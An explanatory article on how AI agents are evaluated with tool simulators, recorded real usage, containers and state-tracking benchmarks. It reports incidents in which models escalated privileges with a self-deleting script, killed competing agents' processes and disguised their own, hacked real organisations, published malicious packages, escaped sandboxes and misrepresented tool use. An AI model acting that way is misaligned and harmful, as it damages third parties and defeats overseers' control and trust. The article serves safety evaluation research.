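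During a test, these programs compute the responses from a stored tree of data in which, for example, a user has calendars and each calendar has events. The researchers filled the trees partly with real posts stripped of personal details, and replaced sensitive fields such as phone numbers with fake values. The language model can still make mistakes when it writes a program, but these are ordinary bugs that recur in the same way in every run, and a programmer can find and fix them.

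The researchers tested how closely the programs matched the real tools using the 50 recorded calls to 14 Lark tools mentioned earlier. They had no snapshot of Lark's servers, so they inferred each starting state from the recording. For instance, if Lark had accepted a new event for a calendar, that calendar must already have existed. They then loaded this state into the simulated tool and replayed the call.

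A judge model decided whether each response was a success or a failure, because a real server's status flag sometimes reports success while the message contains an error code. The table compares the researchers' programs with the documentation-only baseline.

| | Programs based on recorded calls | Baseline with documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted, out of 25 | 23 | 12 |
| Invalid calls rejected, out of 25 | 24 | 17 |
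| Overall agreement with Lark | 94% | 58% |
| Similarity of wording to Lark's responses (METEOR score) | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues consider the most harmful errors to be wrongly accepted calls, such as a request to schedule a meeting with an invented user ID. The baseline made eight of these errors and the programs made one.

The advantage is large, but 50 calls is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the programs' accuracy runs from roughly 84% to 98%. The test also used single calls with the right state already loaded, so it doesn't show how far the programs' responses would diverge from Lark's over a long run. The programs would probably do worse on types of calls that nobody had tried on the live service.

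The two versions also differed in what their makers knew about Lark, and the one built with access to real responses did better. The result therefore doesn't show that code is better than a language model at simulating tools. It is evidence for collecting records of real use, whether code or a language model then produces the responses.

MCP-Persona also loses some of the objectivity of state-based scoring. Its software records what the agent changed, but GPT-4o judges whether the change completes the task. Across 970 checkpoints, this judge agreed with humans 91.5% of the time. Some disagreements arose because the judge marked down successful agents for using a different tool than expected. Comparing final databases avoids that problem.

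### Real environments in Anthropic's audits

Petri's auditor originally wrote every tool response itself. For its audits of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also let the target model act in a real environment. If the target does something unplanned there, such as opening an unexpected folder, it sees the folder's actual contents instead of something the auditor made up.

Real responses make an audit more realistic, but this is a one-time improvement, and someone has to gather suitable software and data for each type of task. Even with real responses, Mythos 5 still suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports that in its main set of audits, Mythos 5 raised the possibility unprompted about as often as its predecessor Opus 4.8, and somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Because this compares models rather than environments, it can't show how much difference the real environment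 made.

Accidents provide better evidence for the value of real software. While monitoring its internal traffic, which includes evaluations, Anthropic found that a scaffold fault had put several Mythos 5 agents in the same working directory while they worked on mathematics problems. They shared files and a request limit. Many of the agents shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own, sometimes by disguising the processes' names or starting decoys. Nobody had designed this as a test of how agents compete for resources. If a simulator had answered each agent separately, the agents would have had no shared processes to fight over.

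During a capability evaluation, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files its task required it to change. It inserted a script into a system file. The next time a more privileged process ran that file, the script would give the model access and then delete itself. The model told the user what it had done. An evaluation using a simulator that granted every permission would not have revealed this behaviour.

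Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Evaluators who write their own scenarios can create the conditions for these attempts much more often, but only if they think of those conditions first.

### When a test reaches real systems

The main objection to real software is that an agent can do real damage with it. As Li and colleagues point out, the real world can't be reset after a failed run.

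Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations it had been able to contact had not noticed the access.

In each of these tests, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments.

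At first, all three models involved took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. They differed in how they responded to signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway, and it didn't stop in any of them.
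- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. Early on, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the machines' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped of its own accord.

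Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these differences because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it says Mythos 5 went further than it ideally would have, whatever the model believed.

The evaluators thought they were testing these models in a sealed environment, so the incidents count against any set-up in which a configuration error can connect an agent to live systems. A simulator that intercepts every call is much safer, because a simulated attack produces only text. Simulation doesn't remove the risk entirely, since ADK runs the real version of any tool that the evaluator forgets to configure.

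### What a container can't hold

Defenders of real software can reply that a properly isolated container avoids this harm, because nothing the agent does affects anything outside the machine. The lessons Anthropic drew from the incidents are mostly about making isolation work: checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and telling the model which systems are in scope.

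However, these precautions may not be enough for the most capable models, which most need testing before release and are also the most likely to find flaws in a test environment. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has since reported that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates that incident as low in severity.

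Even a perfectly sealed container can't hold the outside services that agents use. Mythos 5, for example, could publish its malicious package only because it reached a public registry, an online service from which programmers download software. In a sealed container the attempt would have failed. The evaluator would have seen the attempt but not what followed, including the model's belief that the automated scanners installing its package were scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against its risks.

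An evaluator can put a stand-in for the service inside the container, as AppWorld does for Gmail and MCP-Persona does for Lark. But someone has to build each stand-in, and a user may have connected an agent to a dozen services. Each stand-in also needs the right data, because a mailbox can follow the rules of email exactly and still lack the message that a user asked the agent to find.

In the coding agent's session, a container can create repro.py, run it and read it back without guesswork. But if the user then asks the agent to check the fix against a bug report that Zhao emailed, the container has no mailbox to search, so the evaluator needs another way to answer the tool call.

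## The case for giving the simulator records of real use

The bug report that Zhao emailed is in a real mailbox. A simulator working from a description would have to make up the report's text, and a container has no mailbox. But if the original agent opened the email while handling the request, the recorded run contains the text, and the evaluator can give that recording to the simulator.

The case for this approach is that simulators go wrong mostly because they lack information, which records of real use can supply. In the notation used earlier, with D standing for the records, the ideal simulator weighs up the possible states like this:

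P(o | h, a, D) = Σ P(s | h, D) · P(o | s, a), summing over all states s

A recording that includes the text of dates.py rules out every state in which the file contains something else. Records can also help a real simulator with the other factor, P(o | s, a), which depends on the tool's rules. They probably helped the MCP-Persona programs in this way.

### Caches and trained simulators

Some benchmark developers turned to records because the real tools kept breaking. ToolBench tests agents on thousands of public web tools, and as Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls they tried still succeeded. They therefore put a server between the agent and the tools, which tries up to three sources for each response:

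1. It looks for the same tool and the same arguments in a cache of about 165,000 stored responses.
2. If it finds no match, it calls the real tool.
3. If the real tool fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the documentation and up to five recorded calls to that tool.

The server then stores the new response, so later agents that make the same call get the same answer, even if it was invented. This makes the benchmark repeatable but no more accurate. Guo and colleagues weren't aiming for accuracy, since they thought a simulated weather tool only needed to return a reasonable temperature.

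Records quickly become less useful when an agent does something new. Their cache had a match for about 97% of calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it. For two newer models, the rate was 88% to 91% when they worked straight through a task, and 76% to 78% when they used a search method that explores alternative paths. If each call matched independently, a run of ten calls would have a 74% chance of matching throughout at a rate of 97%, but only a 6% chance at 76%.

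The number of stored responses mattered less than one might expect. An earlier version of the cache had 92% of the final entries but matched only about 35% of calls. The entries added last probably came from similar agents working on the same tasks.

In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, the same group (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulator, MirrorAPI, on records. It reads a tool's documentation and a request, then writes the response. The group built it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,400 public tools. GPT-4o wrote some extra pairs in imitation of the real ones, but most of the approach's value depends on the real pairs.

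The table compares simulated responses with real ones by BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Tools in MirrorAPI's training data | Other tools, successful calls | Other tools, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without the training | 7.7–11.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0–14.8 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview | 12.1–15.9 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
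| MirrorAPI | 74.2–86.3 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

MirrorAPI, a small model trained on records of real tool use, came much closer to the real responses than larger models without such records. On successful calls, its lead was much larger for tools it had trained on. Its score for other tools was less than half as high, though still well above those of the other simulators. Its lead was widest on failed calls to unfamiliar tools, perhaps because error messages on one marketplace tend to follow the same few patterns.

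MirrorAPI doesn't receive the agent's earlier calls, so it could not return the four lines that the candidate wrote to repro.py. It also doesn't reproduce outages. Guo and colleagues removed most failed calls from the training data and kept about 10,000 that failed because of bad parameters. They suggest that evaluators add connection failures by hand. These limits matter a great deal when evaluating a coding agent, though little when the agent only looks up the weather.

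### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI described a method for forecasting how often a candidate model will misbehave after release. The method has the model continue recorded conversations that users had with its predecessor.

Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest. The candidate, X, then generates the next response. If X is an agent, the response includes every tool call it makes before it replies to the user.

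An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write a grading prompt for each item and freeze the prompts. For each kind of misbehaviour c, they measure its rate in the simulated responses and use it as the forecast:

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The left side is the rate when X continues conversations from Y's deployment, and the right side is X's rate in its own deployment. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations. They check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecasts were. For chat, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

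One example is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later audited a simulated deployment and found that doing so would have caught the behaviour before release. Unlike Petri, the audit didn't require anyone to think of the behaviour first and write a scenario for it.

However, sampling ordinary use is a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To find such failures, evaluators still need to write scenarios that make them more likely.

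The method simulates only the candidate's next response, so it doesn't show how a user would react or what the candidate would do after that. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tool calls need responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that rebuilding the exact external state is often infeasible, but that a candidate model acting on live systems could leak data or cause damage during the test. It calls resampling with real tool access "both challenging and potentially dangerous". OpenAI therefore uses a tool simulator and gives it four aids based on real use.

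To test them, the researchers took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and it also served as the tool simulator for the candidate model, GPT-5.5.

The file-creation example can show what each aid contributes. Suppose the user's message asked the agent to fix the date-parsing bug and check the fix against Zhao's emailed report. The candidate creates repro.py, runs it, reads dates.py and later reads repro.py back. It then searches for the email and replies to Zhao.

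### The original rollout

The simulator receives a record of everything the original agent did after the user's message, and of the tool responses. It can return a recorded response if the candidate agent makes an identical call, or adapt one if the call is similar.

If the original agent opened dates.py before editing it, the simulator can copy the real text from the recording instead of inventing eighty lines. The recording doesn't contain repro.py, because the original agent never created it, so the simulator has to take that file's four lines from the candidate's own call, as it would without records. When the candidate runs repro.py, the simulator has the text of both files but still has to infer what a real interpreter would print.

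The recording also preserves transient failures. If a test server timed out in the original run, the simulator can make it time out again.

A simulator can also return the wrong part of the recording. If the original agent reopened dates.py after repairing it, the recording includes the repaired version too. If the simulator returned that version before the candidate had changed anything, the candidate would see a file with no bug.

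Williams and colleagues note that the original rollout helps less when the candidate takes a substantially different path. It records only the parts of the external state that the original agent looked at. If that agent opened three files and the candidate opens a fourth, the simulator has to invent that file's contents. The candidate may then base its next step on the invented contents, which takes it further from the original rollout.

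This weakness matters because evaluators care most about cases where the candidate behaves differently from its predecessor. If the older model hit a permission error and stopped, while the candidate tries six ways around it, the recording will contain the error but no responses to the six attempts.

### The code as it stood at the time

A container with the user's codebase helps the simulator answer many of these new calls. It holds the code at the relevant commit, plus any uncommitted files. If a command doesn't need the network or other outside state, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.

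That takes care of every call that involves repro.py, even though the original agent never made any of them.

This is an executable environment like those in the previous section, except that a language model decides which calls to run in it. If the simulator wrongly skipped the command to create repro.py but reported that it had created the file, a later attempt to read it in the container would fail, and the candidate would find the file missing.

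Even if the code matches exactly, the container may differ from the user's machine in other ways. For example, a different clock or time zone could change the output of a script that tests date parsing. If the tests query a company database, they can't run in the container without network access, so the simulator has to predict their result from other evidence.

Williams and colleagues sampled Codex runs for which they had the full code state. An evaluator with less complete records would probably get less help from the container. Williams and colleagues also suggest extending the idea beyond coding by supplying other files that a task needs, such as a spreadsheet the user had attached.

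### Past calls from other conversations

The simulator can also search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. These records give it examples of what a tool's responses normally look like, including the wording of its errors. They are most useful when the candidate uses a tool that the original agent didn't use, or uses one of the same tools in a new way.

For repro.py, the database might contain the exact form of the message that confirms a new file, or the format of the error when a script crashes. But records of other conversations can't show what this candidate wrote to the file.

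If the candidate searches the mailbox for Zhao's report, the simulator can look up earlier email searches to see which fields they return and in what order. It can then write a convincing search result with an email from Zhao at the top. But if it has no record of that email, it will have to invent the bug that Zhao describes. The response will be plausible but won't match the real email, and the candidate may rewrite a correct fix to satisfy a complaint that Zhao never made.

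The simulator might copy another person's email from the database into its response. This would misrepresent the user's mailbox and could expose private information to anyone who read the transcript. The developer therefore has to remove identifying details from the records, preferably while keeping the structure that makes the examples useful.

### Read-only access to live services

The simulator's best source for Zhao's email is the real mailbox. Williams and colleagues let the simulator query read-only versions of network services and connectors to work out what a call would probably have returned. The simulator can search the mailbox and copy the real report into its response, even if the original agent never opened it. It can also look up a web page or a ticket that no recording contains.

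The service may have changed since the original conversation. If Zhao later wrote to say that the fix worked, the simulator might find that message and pass it to the candidate before the candidate had finished the fix. This could happen because the mailbox is current while the code in the container is months old. To avoid it, the simulator would have to leave out anything that arrived after the user's message, which is possible for dated emails but harder for a web page that has only a current version.

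A read-only service also can't reflect the candidate's own writes. When the candidate replies to Zhao, the simulator reports that the message was sent, but nothing reaches the real mailbox. If the candidate then opens the sent folder, the service returns a list without the reply.

If s is the state of the real service and a is the candidate's next call, the service can supply O(s, a). But after the candidate's write w, the correct response is O(s′, a), where s′ = T(s, w). The simulator has to work out how the two responses differ and edit the service's response to match.

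The simulator can easily account for a single sent message by adding it to the top of the message list. Writes with wider effects are harder to simulate. If the candidate moves a meeting, for example, several people's calendars change, and someone who was free at three o'clock no longer is. If the candidate pushes repro.py to a shared repository, the real repository's automatic tests never run on it, so the simulator has to make up their result.

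Mistakes by the simulator could distort a safety test. Suppose the candidate deletes a record from a customer database because it thinks the record is a duplicate. If the simulator then relied on the read-only service, it would return the record as if it had never been deleted. The candidate might conclude that the deletion had failed and try a more destructive command. The evaluator would then record reckless behaviour that the simulator had helped to cause.

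Read-only access reduces the danger of live tools but doesn't remove it. A request for a web page can carry confidential text in its address, and that text leaves the company even if the request changes nothing on the receiving server. The evaluator therefore has to decide which requests the simulator may forward.

Each aid that Williams and colleagues tested improved realism on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up. Without any aids, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

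This is good evidence that missing information was a large part of the problem, since the simulator was the same model throughout. But the container also runs code, which reduces computation errors too. The improvement therefore doesn't show how well the simulator would do with the same information if it had to work out every response itself.

### Real materials for invented scenarios

Records can also improve tests in which the evaluator chooses the situation. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) give Petri's auditor a library of real materials so that it has to invent less.

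The researchers fill the library by hand with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. Each section has a file with advice and an index that describes the contents and suggests when to use them. The auditor has tools to list directories and read files, so it can check the index, open a few promising items, and copy or adapt them. Two more tools help it add the material to the scenario.

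In one scenario, the auditor asks the target to repair a plotting program without changing its tests, one of which is impossible to pass. The researchers want to see whether the target tampers with that test. The library includes code with a real bug from the plotting package Matplotlib, so the auditor doesn't have to write a plotting program from scratch. The auditor still invents the user and the impossible test, and writes the tool responses.

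The library therefore makes an invented case look like real work but, unlike OpenAI's records, doesn't show what happened in any particular case. For example, an auditor could give the target a real version of dates.py to repair, but the auditor would have to rely on the conversation for repro.py and keep the copied files consistent as the target changed them.

Kissane and colleagues report that the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of this kind. Less relevant codebases worked almost as well, although the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own. However, when the judge correctly identified a test, it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often if the auditor had used the library. The researchers suspect that real codebases make the environment more complicated, so the auditor has more trouble keeping track of it and working out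 the right response.

According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, DISH (Deployment Imitating SWE-agent Harness) runs the target inside a real coding scaffold, which can be Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The scaffold runs in a container and supplies its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer provides them.

According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, DISH intercepts most of the target's tool calls and sends them to the auditor, which writes the responses. A few planning tools run normally, such as the one that keeps the target's to-do list. If the target creates a four-line file called repro.py, the call has exactly the form that the real scaffold requires, but the file is never written to the container's disk. When the target reads the file back, the auditor has to reproduce those four lines.

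A real scaffold also adds information to the conversation, such as the date, the operating system and the working directory. These details describe the container and may contradict the scenario. For instance, the scaffold might give the working directory as /root when the scenario is set on an employee's laptop. DISH searches for these passages by their format and lets the auditor rewrite them before they reach the target. If a scaffold's developers changed the format, a passage could probably go undetected until someone updated the search.

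A fixed scaffold also makes tests easier to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that the default auditor invents new data and even new scaffolding for each run, so two runs of the same scenario may differ in many ways. DISH keeps the prompt and tools constant, but the auditor still makes up the files and tool responses, so these can vary as much as before.

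### Who has the records

Outside researchers can use much of this work. The resource library is now part of Petri, DISH is open source, and Guo and colleagues have published MirrorAPI and its data. These all draw on public tools or general materials. But forecasting how often a model will misbehave with real users requires a representative sample of their conversations, which are private.

OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to such data than external auditors do. It tried WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. OpenAI had five of its recent models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these responses were informative but less accurate than those based on recent private data.

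WildChat is of little help with agents because its chat transcripts don't include the user's repository or mailbox. Williams and colleagues caution that similar public substitutes would need separate validation for agents, and call for newer public datasets with more tool use.

Even OpenAI can't use all of its users' activity. Its chat forecasts used only conversations from people who let the company improve its models with their data, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For agents, it used its own employees' work. To do the same with customers' work, it would need their code as it stood at the time and permission to query their connected accounts, and many customers would presumably refuse.

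A company that runs its own agents may be better placed than an outside auditor to use this procedure. Before switching to a new model, it could apply the procedure to its own logs, with read-only access to services it already controls. It would have to save uncommitted files and other state with each run, though, because the user will probably have changed or deleted them by the time a new model is ready for testing.

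## Whether a language model can keep track of changing state

Even a simulator with good records and a container has to keep track of some changes by itself, such as a meeting that the candidate has moved. A simulator that works from a description has to keep track of every change.

To keep track of changing state, a simulator has to work out the current state from everything that has happened so far and apply the next call to it correctly. One benchmark published in 2026 gives models the current state and tests only whether they can apply the next call. Another gives them only the history, so they have to do both.

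### Updating a state that the model can see

Liu and colleagues built the EnvSimBench benchmark from 400 single tool calls in 167 small coded environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. An agent made the calls, and a program recorded the state before and after each one. The model under test is given the state before the call and the tool's code, and it writes the response and lists the changes that the call makes.

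A program applies this list, Δ̂, to the earlier state s and checks whether the result equals the true new state s′:

Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′

The state counts as correct only if every field matches. The response text, which has its own score, has to match exactly too.

The researchers sorted the samples by whether the call succeeded and how many changes it made. They further divided the calls that changed nothing by whether the call had any arguments. Of the 400 calls, 100 changed nothing, including 20 that failed. The other 300 made between one and twelve changes.

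Seven models got the new state right in 32.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 42.3% (Qwen3.5-397B) of samples. These totals overstate the models' ability, because a program that always answered "nothing changed" would score 25%. On the 300 calls that do change the state, the models scored between 10.0% and 23.0%. Turning on reasoning raised the best score only to 24.7%. GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI used as its tool simulator, scored 22.7% with or without reasoning.

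A larger set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12, shows where the models fail.

| Changes the call makes | Correct new state, worst to best model | Correct response text, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 24–100% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

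The difficulty depends on the kind of changes a call makes as well as their number. Models do well when a call repeats one simple change, but badly when each change needs its own reasoning. Six models correctly updated a property's calendar after a call that blocked ten consecutive dates. When a login system accepts a one-time password, it has to mark the password as used, update the records of the attempt and the session, and store the time, and no model got all of these changes right.

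The benchmark is stricter than it needs to be because some of the values it checks are unpredictable. For the six models with figures reported by Liu and colleagues, 23% to 28% of failures on calls with three or more changes involved a value such as a clock reading or a generated ID. A simulator in ordinary use could make up such a value, as it could make up Zhao's user ID. But even if the models had got everything else in those samples right, the best would have been correct on only about 42% of calls with three or more changes.

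Training helps with small updates. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 examples from other environments. The fine-tuned model beat all seven larger models by up to ten percentage points on calls that made one to four changes, but it was right 2% of the time on calls that made five.

### Reconstructing the state from the history

A simulator often has no complete, up-to-date copy of the state. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests models under this condition, with 1,632 tasks covering code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer service. In each task, the model is given the earlier calls and responses and has to predict the response to the next call.

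The researchers get the correct response by running that call on real software or on simulators they programmed with fixed rules. A program compares the prediction with the correct response. A judge model that can see the correct response decides only the cases the program can't settle, such as a game result stated in different words.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, solving 49.6% of the tasks. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and Laguna S2.1 came last with 2.5%. Every model failed the same 631 tasks. Refusals lowered the scores of four Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came third even though safeguards against cyberattacks blocked about 41% of its answers.

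GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released five months before Astra, scored 25.2%. Astra's lead suggests that models are getting better at this. Liu and colleagues tested models older than Astra, so their results may understate what the newest ones can do.

On average, the 20 models succeeded 43.5% of the time when the final call changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects it named, and 5.1% when it also affected other objects, as when cancelling an order changes the stock count. Models also did worse when the answer depended on something from more than 40 turns earlier, with 11.4% correct compared with 42.3%.

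However, these gaps don't show that far-reaching effects or distant events cause the errors. Almost all tasks in the hardest category are long artificial audits, which require many values at once and count as failed if any value is wrong. GPT-5.5 failed one of them because it gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also made the total wrong. It got the other 88 fields right.

Models succeeded on 52% of the 24 far-reaching tasks for which Saban and colleagues measured how far the effects spread, rather than assuming it from the task's design. The gap between recent and distant events also disappeared when the researchers compared only tasks built from the same template, although few of those tasks looked back more than about 300 turns.

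One type of audit gives better evidence of whether a model can track changing state. Each resource in a business system has a number called its capability, which determines who may approve changes to it. In one example, the history sets a resource's capability to 819 and then changes it 48 times through operations on linked resources. The system's responses confirm each change but never show the number. To answer the final call, the model must determine which of a series of requests the system should allow.

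The correct capability at that point is 89. Astra got this number, but Grok got 262. Grok then applied the approval rules correctly to the wrong number and denied a request that the real system allowed. Across 76 audits of this kind, Astra had the exact capability for 84% of requests and Grok for about 4%. A separate program the researchers wrote from the same rules reproduced all 76 correct answers.

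Ordinary tools are usually less opaque than this, because an agent can read back a value it has changed. Effort also affects the scores. On 357 of the hardest audits, GPT-6 Sol declined to compute the answer 285 times, usually after little reasoning. An evaluator might get better results from the same model by having it write down the state after every call. But the model would have to update that record correctly, which the models Liu and colleagues tested often failed to do.

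AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released with its simulator Qwen-AgentWorld, uses a judge model to compare each prediction with the real output. According to Saban and colleagues, the judge scores format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Because it grades the response as a whole, readers can't tell from a low score whether the simulator failed to account for an earlier write or added up a column wrongly.

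Qwen-AgentWorld's developers trained it to predict tool responses, but it got only 14.5% of Saban and colleagues' tasks right and ranked 15th. A specialised simulator from Patronus AI, where the researchers work, got 5.2% and ranked 19th. They didn't test the model that Qwen-AgentWorld was built from, so these results don't show whether its training helped.

### Typical errors

In one of Liu and colleagues' samples, an agent returns a piece of equipment, and the tool's code updates four fields and adds an entry to a log. Five of the six models whose answers the researchers describe left out the log entry. Without that entry, an agent that later checked the log would find no sign of the return. The sixth model, GPT-5.4, added the entry under a generated key that didn't match the real one. Models often leave out new records. When a call should have made three or more changes, including a new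 record, and the model got the state wrong, the new record was missing in 68% to 79% of cases.

Over a long history, a simulator may also return an old value. In the audits, 31% of Grok's wrong answers for capability were numbers that the same resource had held earlier. Random guesses would have matched an earlier value about 7% of the time.

A model can report success for a call that should fail. In a game used by Saban and colleagues, a player can craft only a limited number of items. The player had reached the limit in earlier turns, so the real game returned an error when the player tried to craft another item. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed. Its response looks right to anyone who reads only that call, because the game had set the limit eleven turns earlier. The mistake is avoidable, since 13 of the 20 models got the task right.

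**A model can invent a rule that blocks a valid action.** In another of Liu and colleagues' samples, the real tool accepts all three submitted wildlife sightings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, although one of these was 38.75, roughly the latitude of Lisbon. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The models had been given the tool's code, which contained neither rule.

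Models can also contradict the state they are given. When an agent tried to mark a task as completed, DeepSeek responded that the task was already complete, although its prompt gave the status as in progress. Gemini responded that an unfinished dependency prevented the update, and MiniMax-M2.7 responded that the task couldn't be found.

**An object that changes between reads.** Suppose the simulator has invented eighty lines for dates.py. The candidate later searches the repository for parse_date, and the simulator reports a match on line 112 of dates.py. Each response is believable by itself, but a file of eighty lines has no line 112. Saban and colleagues include 110 tasks in which a model has to give consistent values for an object that the agent reaches in different ways. The best model solved 20 of them, and every model failed the same 86. Some of these tasks are long audits, though,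 so a failure doesn't always mean that the model contradicted itself.

A simulator can avoid this error if it always has access to its earlier responses and checks them. Strands Agents' ToolSimulator limits the number of past calls it keeps by default, so it would lose the eighty lines in a longer run.

### Errors over a long run

Both benchmarks test one call at a time, starting from a correct state or history. An agent's run can include hundreds of calls, and the simulator has to build on its own earlier responses. If each response is right with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all n responses are right is

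P(all right) = pⁿ

| Chance that each response is right | 10 calls | 100 calls | 300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A simulator that gets one response in fifty wrong would pass most spot checks, but about seven in eight runs of 100 calls would contain at least one error.

The benchmark scores give only a rough estimate of p, because both teams chose harder calls than an agent typically makes. Suppose a run has 100 calls, of which 20 make one change each and the rest only read data. In Liu and colleagues' larger test, the best model updated the state correctly after 81% of calls that made one change. At that rate, the chance of getting all 20 updates right is 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%. The chance would be somewhat higher if some of those errors were only clock readings that the model couldn't have predicted.

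The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. If a simulator fails to track a write, every later read of that object may be wrong. Errors can also share a cause. A simulator that wrongly rejects 38.75 as an invalid latitude will probably reject the next valid latitude too. Errors will therefore tend to cluster in certain runs.

When errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts. Suppose a simulator handles ten runs of 100 calls, with no errors in nine runs and twenty in the other. It is right on 98% of calls, but 90% of the runs are error-free, compared with the 13% the formula predicts. The run with errors is much worse than the average suggests, and an evaluator should probably discard it.

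The error rate may also change during a run. As the agent changes more objects, the simulator has more state to track, so its accuracy on the first ten calls could be a poor guide to its accuracy on the last ten. But some errors disappear unnoticed. If the simulator gets one line of repro.py wrong and the agent then overwrites the whole file, the mistake no longer affects the state.

Many errors, such as a wrong timestamp that the agent never reads, won't affect the agent. If only one error in ten affects something the agent later reads or does, a 2% error rate means that 0.2% of responses contain an error that matters. The chance of getting through 100 calls without one is about 82%. But the share of errors that matter depends on the agent and the test. A missing log entry makes no difference to an agent that never opens the log, but it would spoil a test of whether the agent checks the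 log before acting.

### Why a judge model may miss a wrong state

Simulators get high ratings from judge models. Tang and colleagues' simulator, for example, has only 8 billion parameters but averaged above 4 out of 5 for consistency and fidelity. Defenders of simulation can argue that if a model that small can stay consistent, state tracking might not be much of a problem.

However, Tang and colleagues' tasks probably gave the simulator little state to track. The researchers designed the tasks to need only one to three tool calls and took the tools from a public marketplace of web services in categories such as weather and social media. A weather lookup, for example, changes nothing that later responses would have to reflect. Good ratings on such tasks support using simulators for short, simple requests but don't show how well a simulator would keep track of a database over a hundred calls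 that change it.

A judge that reads a transcript also sees only the tool responses. Four of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested still gave an exactly correct response at least half of the time when they got the state wrong after a call with three or more changes. A judge could not detect such an error until a later call read the affected object, which may never happen in a short run.

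Even if a later response reveals the error, the judge has to track the state to notice it. Saban and colleagues gave a judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the correct next state for nearly all of their tasks and asked whether it was consistent with the history, without saying that it was correct. Six human annotators had all rated the same 78 of the released tasks and given every one full marks for consistency. Terra scored nine of these below 4 out of 5.

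In five of the nine cases, Terra recalculated a sum, a count or a code from the history and got a different answer. The researchers replayed the database commands for two of these cases and confirmed that Terra was wrong. These were false alarms, but a judge that miscalculates could also approve an incorrect sum.

Using a judge from a different company may not help much, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Models from three companies rejected the same valid latitudes. A judge that makes this mistake would rate the rejection as reasonable and might mark down a simulator that correctly accepted the sightings.

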